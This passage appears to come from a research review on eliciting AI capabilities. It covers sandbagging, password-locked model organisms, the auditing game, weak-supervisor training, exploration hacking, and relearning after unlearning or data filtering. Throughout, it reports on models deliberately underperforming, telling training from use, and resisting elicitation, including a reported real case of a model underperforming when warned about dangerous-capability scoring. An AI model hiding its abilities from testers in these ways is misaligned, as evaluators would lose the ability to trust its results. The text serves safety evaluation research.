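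Testers sometimes deliberately make the training tasks different from the test tasks, because a model trained on the dangerous task itself may learn it. Redwood thinks that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could learn to misbehave whenever "2024" appears in its prompt. Less similar training tasks reduce this problem, but they make it easier for a model to cooperate in training and sandbag in the test.

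Supervised fine-tuning also creates a difference between training and testing that testers may not intend. In training, the model predicts the next words of a demonstration that someone else wrote, while in the test it continues its own text. Models may be able to tell the two apart, because other people's text contains words that they would have been unlikely to choose. A model could therefore imitate the demonstrations faithfully and still do badly whenever it recognises its own writing. Testers can make the two harder to tell apart by mixing human and model passages irregularly in the demonstrations. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own attempts.

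Whether training penalises underperformance depends on the quality of the demonstrations or of the grading. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate demonstrations, so it does not reliably bring out a skill that the demonstrator lacks. Reinforcement learning with human graders only works if the graders can tell underperformance from a good attempt. Graders can take much longer than the model, for example by spending a week assessing what an agent did in five minutes. That may be enough until models are far better than people, but a model can surpass people at narrow tasks much sooner. For instance, it might recognise the author of an anonymous account by their writing style, which a tester in a hurry would miss.

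Fine-tuning a model to imitate people can even make it worse if it works best by rapid trial and error. Redwood notes that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. Automatic marking helps because reinforcement learning can then reward methods that people wouldn't use. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, it can reward any route to the hidden string, but the model still has to come across that route during training.

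Finally, a penalty might not remove sandbagging. Redwood expects that it often will, because "don't sandbag" is a simple lesson and developers can remove refusals, a similar habit, with very few examples. But a handful of costly demonstrations may be too few. Training may also leave the habit in place if a model sandbags on only one training task in a thousand, because removing it would hardly change the model's average result. And some abilities may not come from training on the task at all. For example, a model might be able to keep learning for a month while in use because skills it acquired over shorter periods carry over. Its developers might have no practical way to train it over a whole month, and so no way to make it show this ability.

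In reinforcement learning, a model could also avoid trying the strategies that work, so that training never rewards them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. A simple countermeasure is to have a person suggest a strategy and check whether the model follows it competently. Redwood suggests automating most of this, with one model proposing strategies, another checking how well the tested model carries them out, and a person stepping in when the results look suspiciously poor. Another worry is gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately interferes with how training changes it. Redwood considers this speculative and worries more about ordinary failures.

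These are arguments about what could go wrong. Redwood regards how well elicitation works in practice as an empirical question. Researchers can study this by giving a model a known ability, training it to hide that ability, and checking whether elicitation recovers it.

### Safety margins and re-testing

An imperfect upper limit may still be good enough if it is well below the threshold. A safety margin is the gap a developer leaves between the measured result and the threshold to allow for under-elicitation and later improvement. Goemans and colleagues rely on conservative thresholds to provide this margin when they discuss secret techniques and private training data, but they don't say how conservative the thresholds should be.

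In the capture-the-flag example, the agent's success rate could be as high as 30%, and the pass mark is 35%. Suppose the developer expects better tools and fine-tuning to raise success rates by half over the next six months. The agent's rate could then reach 45%, so the result supports a claim about today but not one about the next six months. To support the longer claim, today's upper bound would have to be below about 23%. This calculation is only as reliable as the forecast, and forecasting what a state might do with secret data is mostly guesswork.

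Re-testing lets the developer forecast over a shorter period. Redwood suggests that the developer test the model under slightly pessimistic assumptions about current tools, rely on the result for a limited time, and then test again with any tools that have appeared since. This works only while the model stays secure on the developer's servers.

The developer also has to decide how long each result stays valid. Barrett and colleagues' review describes DeepMind's rule that if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test are also below the corresponding danger level. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind is trying to improve some of the tested abilities during that time, because a model is more useful when it is aware of its situation. They think a safety case should state which observations would invalidate it.

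### What the EU asks for

European law lets developers formally argue that a model is not capable enough to be classed as having "systemic risk". Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks and meet other duties.

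Article 52 sets out how to contest the presumption. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the limit, or of learning that it will. It may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with the notification that its model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the additional duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, in which case the provider may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

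In its guidelines, the Commission asks for actual or predicted benchmark results and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's size and training data. It does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption, so the provider has to argue from the model's capabilities. These are compared with the capabilities of other models, so a model well behind the leaders might qualify for an exemption and still be able to help with a dangerous task. The standard also rises as the leading models improve. Low scores help the provider's case, so the provider has little incentive to elicit the model's best performance.

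The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. The law's best-known change postpones many of the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The procedure for contesting the presumption appears to be unchanged, since the European Commission's consolidated text from 27 July 2026, *Article 52*, marks no passage as amended.

The Code of Practice of 2025 sets out the details for models that do count as having systemic risk. Signing it is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that providers who adhere to it are complying with the Act. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by fine-tuning the model and adjusting computation, scaffolds, tools and prompts. They must match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in each risk scenario, which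 is human-bounding in Redwood's terms, as well as the tools and scaffolds that they expect in ordinary use. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers.

The Code requires evaluation teams to have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores. It gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate length for most evaluations. Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless they search for some and find none, or the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already passed. To count as similarly safe, a model must score no higher than the earlier one on light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and raise no new risk scenarios. The signatory must also allow a sufficiently wide safety margin for what it does not know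 about the earlier model.

These rules mostly govern the effort that goes into a test. A signatory could follow them all and still test a model that performs well during fine-tuning and underperforms afterwards. The Code sets no standard for showing that elicitation has worked, although it lists model organisms (models with a deliberately planted flaw) among the methods evaluators can use.

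## Experiments on models with a known hidden ability

A low score after fine-tuning may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the fine-tuning failed to bring it out. To learn how well an elicitation method works, researchers test it on model organisms, which are models deliberately built to have a hidden ability, and measure how much of that ability the method recovers.

### Password-locked models

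The standard design comes from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained password-locked models, which answer like a strong model when the prompt contains a set phrase (the password) and like a much weaker one otherwise. A tester without the password sees only the weak answers, but the researchers can use it to confirm that the model still has the ability.

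In their terms, a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt does not supply the capability itself. For example, a prompt may ask the model to translate like a professional, but may not include a French dictionary. A capability is hidden from testers if such a prompt exists but they don't know it.

The usual measure of success is the share of the hidden performance that a method recovers:

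recovery = (score after elicitation − score without password) / (score with password − score without password).

Suppose a model solves 20% of problems without the password and 70% with it. If it solves 60% after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning has recovered 80% of the hidden performance. Recovery can exceed 100% because training sometimes makes a model better than it was with the password.

Greenblatt and colleagues used a password to lock models of about seven billion parameters on four realistic tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. They then fine-tuned the models on good answers without the password. When the answers were long texts, one demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. A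 one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models became better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their own level with the password. More demonstrations of the same quality did not bring them up to that level. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of a test Anthropic published in 2024, which fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier version of Claude.

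The effect of training usually spread from one subject to another. Demonstrations from one branch of maths restored performance in the others, and this generally held even when each branch had its own password. On the multiple-choice questions, the spread varied by subject. Demonstrations from a subject in which the model had never learned to hide its ability were not very effective.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where testers can recognise a correct answer but cannot write one. This recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining errors, but only if the locked model already gave correct answers sometimes. In maths, its visible answers were so poor that there was little to reward during training. The method is therefore least reliable when a model looks least capable, which is also when a developer is most likely to claim that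 it lacks the ability.

### Comparing the methods

Hofstätter and colleagues compared several elicitation methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), using password-locked models and a hardened variety whose internal activity, as well as its answers, changes when the password is missing. According to a summary by Le, Tan and Williams-King in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities, but steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, could not. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

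Le and colleagues tested that conclusion on eleven password-locked models of their own, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On school science questions, fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the hidden performance. Adding random noise to the weights, which other researchers had proposed to disrupt the hiding, recovered at most 3%.

Le and colleagues also found a form of steering that works, which sets one component of the model's internal activity to the value it takes when the model answers honestly. It recovered 94% to 101%. On the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 94% and 99% for two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. Testers first need some examples of the model answering honestly, however. Le and colleagues usually got these by using the password, which a real tester would not have. In a trial that never used the password, recovery on questions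 about hazardous knowledge fell to about 28%.

Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden performance in the hardened model that Le and colleagues built, even though the model scored close to the original when given the password. A tester who relied on fine-tuning alone would have seen a low score and might have reported that the ability was missing.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for fine-tuning on the Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered correctly after each treatment, not the share of hidden performance recovered. "Base" is the original model and "instruct" is the version trained to follow instructions.

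| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Hardened, base | Hardened, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's answer for it | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Random noise in the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
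| Adjusting selected internal components | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

On the ordinary locked models, five examples in the prompt did far better than fine-tuning, which contradicts the results of Greenblatt and Le. The most likely reason is the amount of training data. Niyigaba and colleagues used four demonstrations in their main comparison, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. The demonstrations also came from a general-knowledge test and may have differed from the questions on which the models' ability was hidden. A model's failure after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that it lacks an ability, unless the testers say how many demonstrations they used and where those came from.

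Prompting is even less predictable from one model to another. In a separate experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues told ordinary models to underperform and then added five solved examples. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions rose from 27% to 73% for Qwen3-32B but fell from 24% to 16% for Mistral-24B. No method in the table is best for all four models. Since any one method may fail, a tester facing an unknown model would do better to try several and keep the highest score.

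Results also depend on how answers are scored. Le and colleagues' steering method seemed to recover 89% of the hidden performance of the hardened model from *The Elicitation Game* when they scored only the answer letter. But the model's longer text was often incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers. Such a model could pass a multiple-choice test about a weapon without being able to explain how to build one.

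### The auditing game

In all these experiments, the researchers knew that the models were hiding something, but testers of a new model don't know whether it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic exercise that AISI ran with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, some of which hid an ability. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were hiding one, and on which tests, without knowing how many of the five were doing so.

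Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, had hidden abilities, and both were based on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on capture-the-flag hacking challenges. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were harmless and based on other models. To confuse the testers, the red team had made Baobab overuse double negatives and Maple sometimes switch languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of the small model Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing.

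The tests covered general reasoning, programming, hacking, graduate-level science and noughts and crosses. A hiding model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test, so that the referee could be sure the ability existed. The blue team also had an ordinary copy of Llama-3.1-8B as a trusted model for comparison. To win, the team had to be at least 90% confident that each hiding model was hiding something, and at most 50% confident that each harmless model was. It also had to support its accusations with evidence the referee could follow.

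In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It classified one of the five correctly. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train them, and it classified two correctly. Random guessing would have classified two or three correctly on average. The table shows how confident the team was that each model was hiding an ability.

| Model | What it did | First phase | Second phase |
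|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid ability on many tasks | 25%, wrong | 96%, right |
| Oak | Hid ability on hacking challenges | 93%, right | 49%, wrong |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92%, wrong | 92%, wrong |
| Maple | Harmless | 91%, wrong | 49%, right |
| Yew | Harmless | 95%, wrong | 95%, wrong |

After the first phase, the team wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence because of the scoring rules, but that does not explain why it suspected the wrong models.

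Part of the problem was that the team had no good standard for how a harmless model behaves. The team read transcripts, often with the help of AI agents that searched them for signs of deliberate mistakes. One agent flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science test as suspicious because it was so close to 50%. The team also distrusted Yew because it repeated commands that had already failed. Yew was functionally the same as the trusted model, but the team expected more from a model that appeared larger. Cedar's mistakes, in contrast, looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model.

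The team also tried many different prompts, on the theory that a model hiding an ability would improve more than a harmless one. Harmless models often improved just as much, sometimes in response to irrelevant text. Cedar improved less than Yew. With so many combinations of model, task and prompt, the team could not repeat each one often enough to separate real improvements from chance.

The most useful evidence in the first phase came from probes, simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes gave high readings for Cedar across many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, so the team didn't trust them enough to change its verdict. This is a practical weakness of looking inside a model, since even a correct reading is of little use if nobody can tell it from a false one. The probe for Oak didn't work at all.

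The blue team had done better in an earlier trial game with simpler models. In 40 person-hours, it caught one of the two models that were hiding an ability, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the three harmless models. Its methods could catch clumsy underperformance, but this result did not predict how well they would work against models designed to defeat them.

### What one demonstration could do

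In the second phase, the blue team trained the model under test. For each test it had time to try, it trained the model many times on a single transcript in which Anthropic's Claude had solved a task the model found difficult. Cedar's scores rose sharply on one test after another, exceeding those it reached with the password. The team correctly concluded that Cedar had been hiding its abilities.

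It did not have time to train Oak on a hacking challenge, so it trained Oak on reasoning and programming tasks, saw no improvement in hacking, and became less suspicious of Oak. After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one demonstration of a hacking challenge. Oak's score on such challenges rose by 35 percentage points, so the method would probably have exposed Oak too.

Training on a different task worked only for Cedar, the model that underperformed broadly. A single science demonstration raised Cedar's score on the hacking challenges by 17 points, while training on other tasks barely raised Oak's. This is a serious limitation because testers often want to train on a safe task and draw conclusions about a dangerous one. Redwood had warned that such training might leave selective sandbagging in place, as it did with Oak.

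The blue team also tried training the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on the tests did not rise, and most declined. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had recovered hidden abilities in this way. Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training material much closer to the test, which may be why the training worked. The blue team's result means that a helpful-only model may still be underperforming.

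Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers remove possible sandbagging by training on the test task itself. The evidence for this is encouraging but thin, because it comes from only two models, Cedar and Oak, which were both made from the same original. Even if they were independent random examples of the models that matter, two successes out of two would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 78%, by the same formula that gives the bound after a run of failures. Taylor and colleagues say that their exercise offers no statistical guarantees.

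### Eliciting and detecting

Training on one demonstration removed underperformance more reliably than it revealed which models had been underperforming, because harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained ten points on the science test after training, so the blue team continued to suspect it. The trusted model gained ten points on some of the reasoning tasks. Nearly every model improved dramatically at noughts and crosses, most of them to almost 100%. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

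These improvements are mostly harmless when the goal is to estimate a capability ceiling. The ceiling is how well the model can do after a reasonable amount of training, whether it was hiding the skill or simply hadn't shown it. If training teaches the model something new, the measured ceiling will be too high, which errs on the side of caution. An accusation of sandbagging, however, requires evidence that the model was hiding the skill, and the size of the improvement is a poor guide to that. Oak gained 35 points from one demonstration, but its password raised its score by only 13. By the usual measure, that is a recovery of about 270%, so most of the gain cannot have come from the ability that the red team had hidden.

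The blue team's procedure made this worse in one respect, by keeping whichever stage of training scored highest on the test. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so this choice makes harmless models appear to improve, although it is sensible for finding a ceiling.

Adding noise to the weights had the same weakness. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that the best noise setting raised scores by an average of 9% on tasks where a model was hiding its ability and 4% on tasks where it was not. The difference is probably real on average, but it is too small and irregular to show whether a particular model is hiding its ability.

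Checking for scores well below chance can reveal deliberate failure without any training. A model that knows nothing about a four-option question should be right about a quarter of the time, so a much lower score suggests that it recognises the right answers and avoids them. On 100 such questions, guessing gives 17 or fewer correct answers only about 4% of the time. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this test from forensic neuropsychology, where clinicians use it to identify people who fake memory loss. But the small models in that study did not score well below chance when told to underperform, because they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. The test would also miss a model that imitates a weaker one, because the weaker model scores above chance.

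Detection still matters even if a developer can remove underperformance by training. A model that deliberately hides an ability may be untrustworthy in other ways, and a developer who restores the ability without noticing that the model had hidden it misses that warning. Taylor and colleagues add that without detection, it is hard to check whether elicitation has succeeded. The case of Oak also suggests that training on one task may not restore performance on another, so detecting where a model is underperforming helps a tester choose which tasks to train it on.

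### Training with weaker supervisors

The method that worked in the auditing game needs at least one correct answer to a task like those in the test. Redwood had pointed out that this becomes a problem when the model is better at the task than its supervisors. Demonstrations can also lower a model's score, because models that reason at length develop their own style of thinking, and imitating another style may disrupt it.

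The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* reports on an experiment in which Ryd and colleagues tested whether weaker supervisors could restore the performance of a model trained to underperform. A red team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers on instruction, which it did in up to 90% of cases. A blue team then tried to restore its performance in olympiad maths, science questions and competitive programming. The blue team had ten examples with verified answers and, for supervision, either GPT-4o-mini, which is weaker than gpt-oss-120b, or Llama 3.1-8B, which is weaker still.

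Supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o-mini's answers recovered 85% to 94% of full performance, even though many of those answers must have been wrong. With Llama's answers, it recovered only 40% in maths. Ten verified examples alone recovered 83% to 99%, so a few answers known to be correct helped more than many from a poor source.

Reinforcement learning alone nearly always failed. When the weak supervisor marked the attempts, the model learned to write convincing wrong answers, so rewards rose but accuracy did not. Almost none of the maths runs produced any real improvement. When training used only the ten verified examples, the model could no longer fool the supervisor, but it rarely produced a correct answer, so there was almost nothing to reward. Greenblatt and colleagues had run into the same problem with locked models that were very bad at maths.

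The two methods worked much better in sequence. Supervised fine-tuning first disrupted the model's habit of giving wrong answers, so it made some real attempts that reinforcement learning could then reward. Together, the methods recovered 88% to 99% of full performance, even with Llama as the supervisor. In maths, using both raised recovery from 40% to 88%.

This depended on the model being unable to tell training from ordinary use. In a further experiment, the red team gave the model clues to help it tell them apart. With Llama as the supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% in maths and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs, supervised fine-tuning reduced the underperformance, but reinforcement learning then partly brought it back because the model learned to answer correctly in training and kept its ability to underperform elsewhere.

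The difference is large enough to determine whether a test is useful. Suppose a model scores 44% on a dangerous proxy task after this kind of training. If the training recovers 88% of full performance, the model's real level is about 50%, and a modest safety margin would cover the gap. If it recovers only 36%, the model could be capable of solving every problem. A developer who relies on this training therefore needs evidence that the model can't tell when it has ended. Removing obvious differences in prompts and system settings would help, but a capable model may notice subtler ones.

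Reinforcement learning usually improves a model, but it can fail to reveal a hidden ability. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can be trained to resist elicitation by reinforcement learning, although supervised training on good examples quickly restored the abilities. If reward doesn't rise during reinforcement learning, that is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability when testers have not also tried supervised training.

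### Planted and natural underperformance

The main doubt about all these results is whether underperformance that researchers train into a model resembles underperformance that arises by itself. A password-locked model has learned a simple rule to perform badly unless a certain phrase is present. It usually learned this rule in a short burst of training after acquiring the ability, and another short burst may be enough to undo it. If a model underperformed because of goals it had developed over a long period of training, the underperformance might be connected with much of its other behaviour.

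Some evidence suggests that planted underperformance can be fragile. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on answers from the weak model that the locked models already imitated. This should have left their performance unchanged, but it improved slightly on two of the four tasks. Other researchers have found that many model organisms stop misbehaving after unrelated training, such as training to talk like a pirate. When a sophisticated technique restores such a model's performance, it may have worked only because almost any training would have.

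Greenblatt and colleagues tested this worry by training tiny models to hide an ability from the start, instead of training them to hide it later. The task was to apply a series of simple functions to a row of digits. These models took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that learned to hide the ability later. The number was still small, which is reassuring, but the models had only 18 million parameters and the task was a toy problem.

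Different ways of causing underperformance also have different effects inside a model. Le and colleagues compared models that underperformed because of an instruction, supervised fine-tuning, or reinforcement learning. Their steering method could undo all three kinds of underperformance, but only when calibrated on the same kind. When they calibrated it on models instructed to underperform and applied it to models fine-tuned to underperform, it recovered almost none of the lost performance. Testers don't know in advance which kind a new model might have, and underperformance that arises naturally could differ from all three.

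Natural underperformance could be easier to catch in some ways. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models were trained when and how to underperform, so they didn't need to work it out. A model that had to plan this itself might do so in its written reasoning, where testers could read it. But it might also recognise an attempt at elicitation and adapt, which a simple lock cannot do.

Researchers have begun to find models that underperform without having been trained to do so. A post called *model organisms of sandbagging in the wild* reports that a model gave less detailed advice about antidepressants to a user stressed about a planned bank robbery than to one stressed about an exam, though the effect was mild. In *Propensities Please* (2026), the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 underperformed on 43% of data-analysis questions when a note said that high scores would count as a sign of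 dangerous capability, and on none without the note.

Cases like these could make better tests of elicitation than password-locked models, because nobody had to train the model to underperform. Removing the note shows what the model can do, just as entering the password would. But this works only because the underperformance depends on something testers can remove. If a model hid an ability in every setting they could think of, they would have nothing to compare its score with.

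## Experiments on whether a removed or masked capability comes back

Developers can try to remove a dangerous ability after training, or keep the relevant material out of the training data. To argue that either step puts the model below the threshold, they have to show that the model really lacks the ability.

An ability is masked when the model has it but an unrelated fault stops it from showing, for example when the model reaches its word limit before answering. An ability is suppressed when later training has taught the model not to show it. Password-locked models are artificial examples of suppression, and unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge or a skill from a finished model, may also produce it. An ability is absent when the model never learned it. Someone who holds the weights could train a capable model in all three cases, but the amount of training needed may differ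 enormously.

Deeb and Roger give removal a precise meaning in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The correct answer is 1948. If unlearning has removed it, the weights should look no different from those of a model that learned and then unlearned 1949. In the notation of information theory,

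*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

where *θ* is the original weights, *U*(*θ*) is the weights after unlearning, *Y* is the answer, and *I* measures how much one reveals about the other. Researchers cannot calculate this for a real model, so they try to bring the answer back.

### How relearning tests work

The basic test is to train the model briefly on the missing subject and see how quickly the ability appears. Suppose a model scores 25% on four-option questions, the same as guessing, and 50 training examples raise its score to 65%. If a control model that was never trained on the subject reaches only 27% after the same training, the first model almost certainly still had the knowledge. If both improve at the same rate, the first model may have had no knowledge left to recover.

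Relearning speed is hard to interpret without a control. Deeb and Roger point out that a model that relearns a subject in a given number of steps may have retained knowledge of it, or the subject may be quick to learn. Some unlearning methods also work by slowing later training, so a model that relearns slowly may still have the knowledge. The ideal control is a second model trained from scratch without the subject, but this is usually too expensive to build.

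The training may also teach the model the facts the testers are looking for. To avoid this, Deeb and Roger make the model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them, and test it on the others. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing some doesn't help with the rest. For example, knowing the year of one historical event is almost no help in working out the year of another. If retraining on some events restores the model's answers about the others, those answers must still have been in the weights.

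Deeb and Roger checked this reasoning with randomly generated birthdays for randomly generated names. They took a model that had never seen the birthdays, trained it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

This method works for facts but not for most skills. Practice on some programming problems makes a model better at others, so Deeb and Roger say their method cannot show whether unlearning has removed the ability to code. The same must be true of breaking into networks, which is also largely a skill.

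### Retraining after unlearning

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Gradient difference trains the model to assign lower probability to the unwanted text while preserving its performance on other text. RMU disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. Each retraining run used 628 facts, and each test used 157 others.

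For facts that the model had learned in its original training, retraining restored at least 88% of the accuracy with every unlearning method tested. This figure is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, with no adjustment for guessing. For example, if the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a ratio of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored about 62%, recovering about 81% of the original's advantage over guessing.

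In one experiment, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU, an unlearning method, until the model's accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%. Retraining still brought its accuracy on the unlearned facts back to a high level.

The results were different for the random birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning shortly before making it unlearn them. Retraining again recovered most of the knowledge after RMU, but it restored less than 35% of the accuracy after the other two methods. If the model had known nearly all the birthdays, this is not much better than guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. Unlearning methods may therefore look better than they are when researchers test them on planted knowledge, just as elicitation methods may when the underperformance is planted.

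A model might also hide only particular facts, so that retraining on other facts doesn't recover them. Deeb and Roger built a model that hid some people's birthdays but gave other people's. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%. But they warn that the test could fail if a model hid each fact in a separate part of its weights. High recovery therefore proves that the knowledge was there, but the test can't prove that it was gone.

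Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested a wider range of methods, using eight to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn biology that could be relevant to weapons. They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge with four options per question. They then tried to recover the knowledge with prompts or by modifying the model's weights or internal activity. The table shows WMDP-Bio scores for the original model and five of the methods, along with a separate rating of how well each model wrote long answers.

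| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best modification | Long answers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

The other three methods ended at 64% or 65% after the best modification. With representation rerouting, the best prompt raised the score by just two points, while modifying the model raised it by 40. A tester who tried only prompts would have considered the method an almost complete success.

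The retraining never took more than 16 steps or 128 examples. A single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

Unlike Deeb and Roger, Che and colleagues did not separate the facts used in training from those in the test, and some of the retraining used biology papers that might have contained answers. But WMDP-Bio has more than a thousand questions, so a rise of 40 percentage points means over 400 more correct answers. The model can hardly have learned that many answers from 128 passages, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

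TAR was the only method that resisted retraining well, but it badly damaged the model, whose writing was often not fluent. Gradient difference did similar damage without removing the knowledge. A developer who reports that an unlearned model resists retraining should therefore also report how well the model performs on other tasks.

Che and colleagues also tested whether retraining can give an upper limit on what prompts could achieve. On 64 of 65 unlearned models, the better of two kinds of retraining did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. It did at least as well as private attacks from AISI on 60. This supports using retraining to estimate the most that customers could achieve if they can only write prompts. But all 65 models came from the same original, and most were successive versions from eight training runs, so the results are far from independent. The exceptions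 also show that retraining can underestimate what a good prompt will do.

### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) included an expensive control that most relearning tests lack. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about weapons-related biology. Because the models were otherwise nearly identical, comparing them shows the effect of removing the documents.

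The strictest version of the filter removed every document that contained at least two words from a list of biological terms, which was 8% to 9% of the total. For documents used in the last stage of training, a milder version sent those with at least two listed words to a classifier, a small model used to check whether they concerned the dangerous subject. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities.

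O'Brien and colleagues also made it harder to score well on the test without knowing the answers. On the full WMDP-Bio test, always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a second format in which the model never saw the options side by side. Choosing the longest answer might explain part of the recovery that Che and colleagues found, but not scores of 57% to 71%.

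O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on text about the missing subject for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models showed "substantial resistance" throughout, withstanding over ten times as much retraining as models with only circuit breaking (another name for representation rerouting). Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text did not improve the filtered models' performance on the dangerous questions, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. Since the Wikipedia text was not about the missing subject, the models with circuit breaking must have had the knowledge all along.

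This is good evidence that filtering left the knowledge absent, whereas circuit breaking had only suppressed it. But withstanding 10,000 steps of retraining is not much protection against a determined attacker. The retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips and used 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 550 billion used in the original training. A state or a large company could do far more, and the experiment does not show what would happen after ten or a hundred times as much retraining. It supports a claim only about attackers who would stop at the amount tested.

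An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well because the summaries contained the answers they hadn't learned in training. Filtering lowers a model's score for some ways of running it, but the set *E* described earlier also includes prompts that supply the missing documents.

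How much this matters depends on the task. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could also read it without the model's help. The questions were easy for a non-expert who had the summary, so good answers don't show that the model could plan a long experiment from many papers. A stronger model might be able to, and it would help people who can find the papers but can't use them.

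Circuit breaking made the models worse at using dangerous information in the prompt, so it complements filtering. However, no combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that both retrained the model and gave it the summary. A developer who tests these attacks only separately could find that a model resists each one, and still release a model that is vulnerable to both together.

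A provider that hosts its own model could keep the missing material in a separate library and open it only to vetted researchers, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. Customers would then have different capability ceilings while using the same weights. This would not work for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can supply their own documents.

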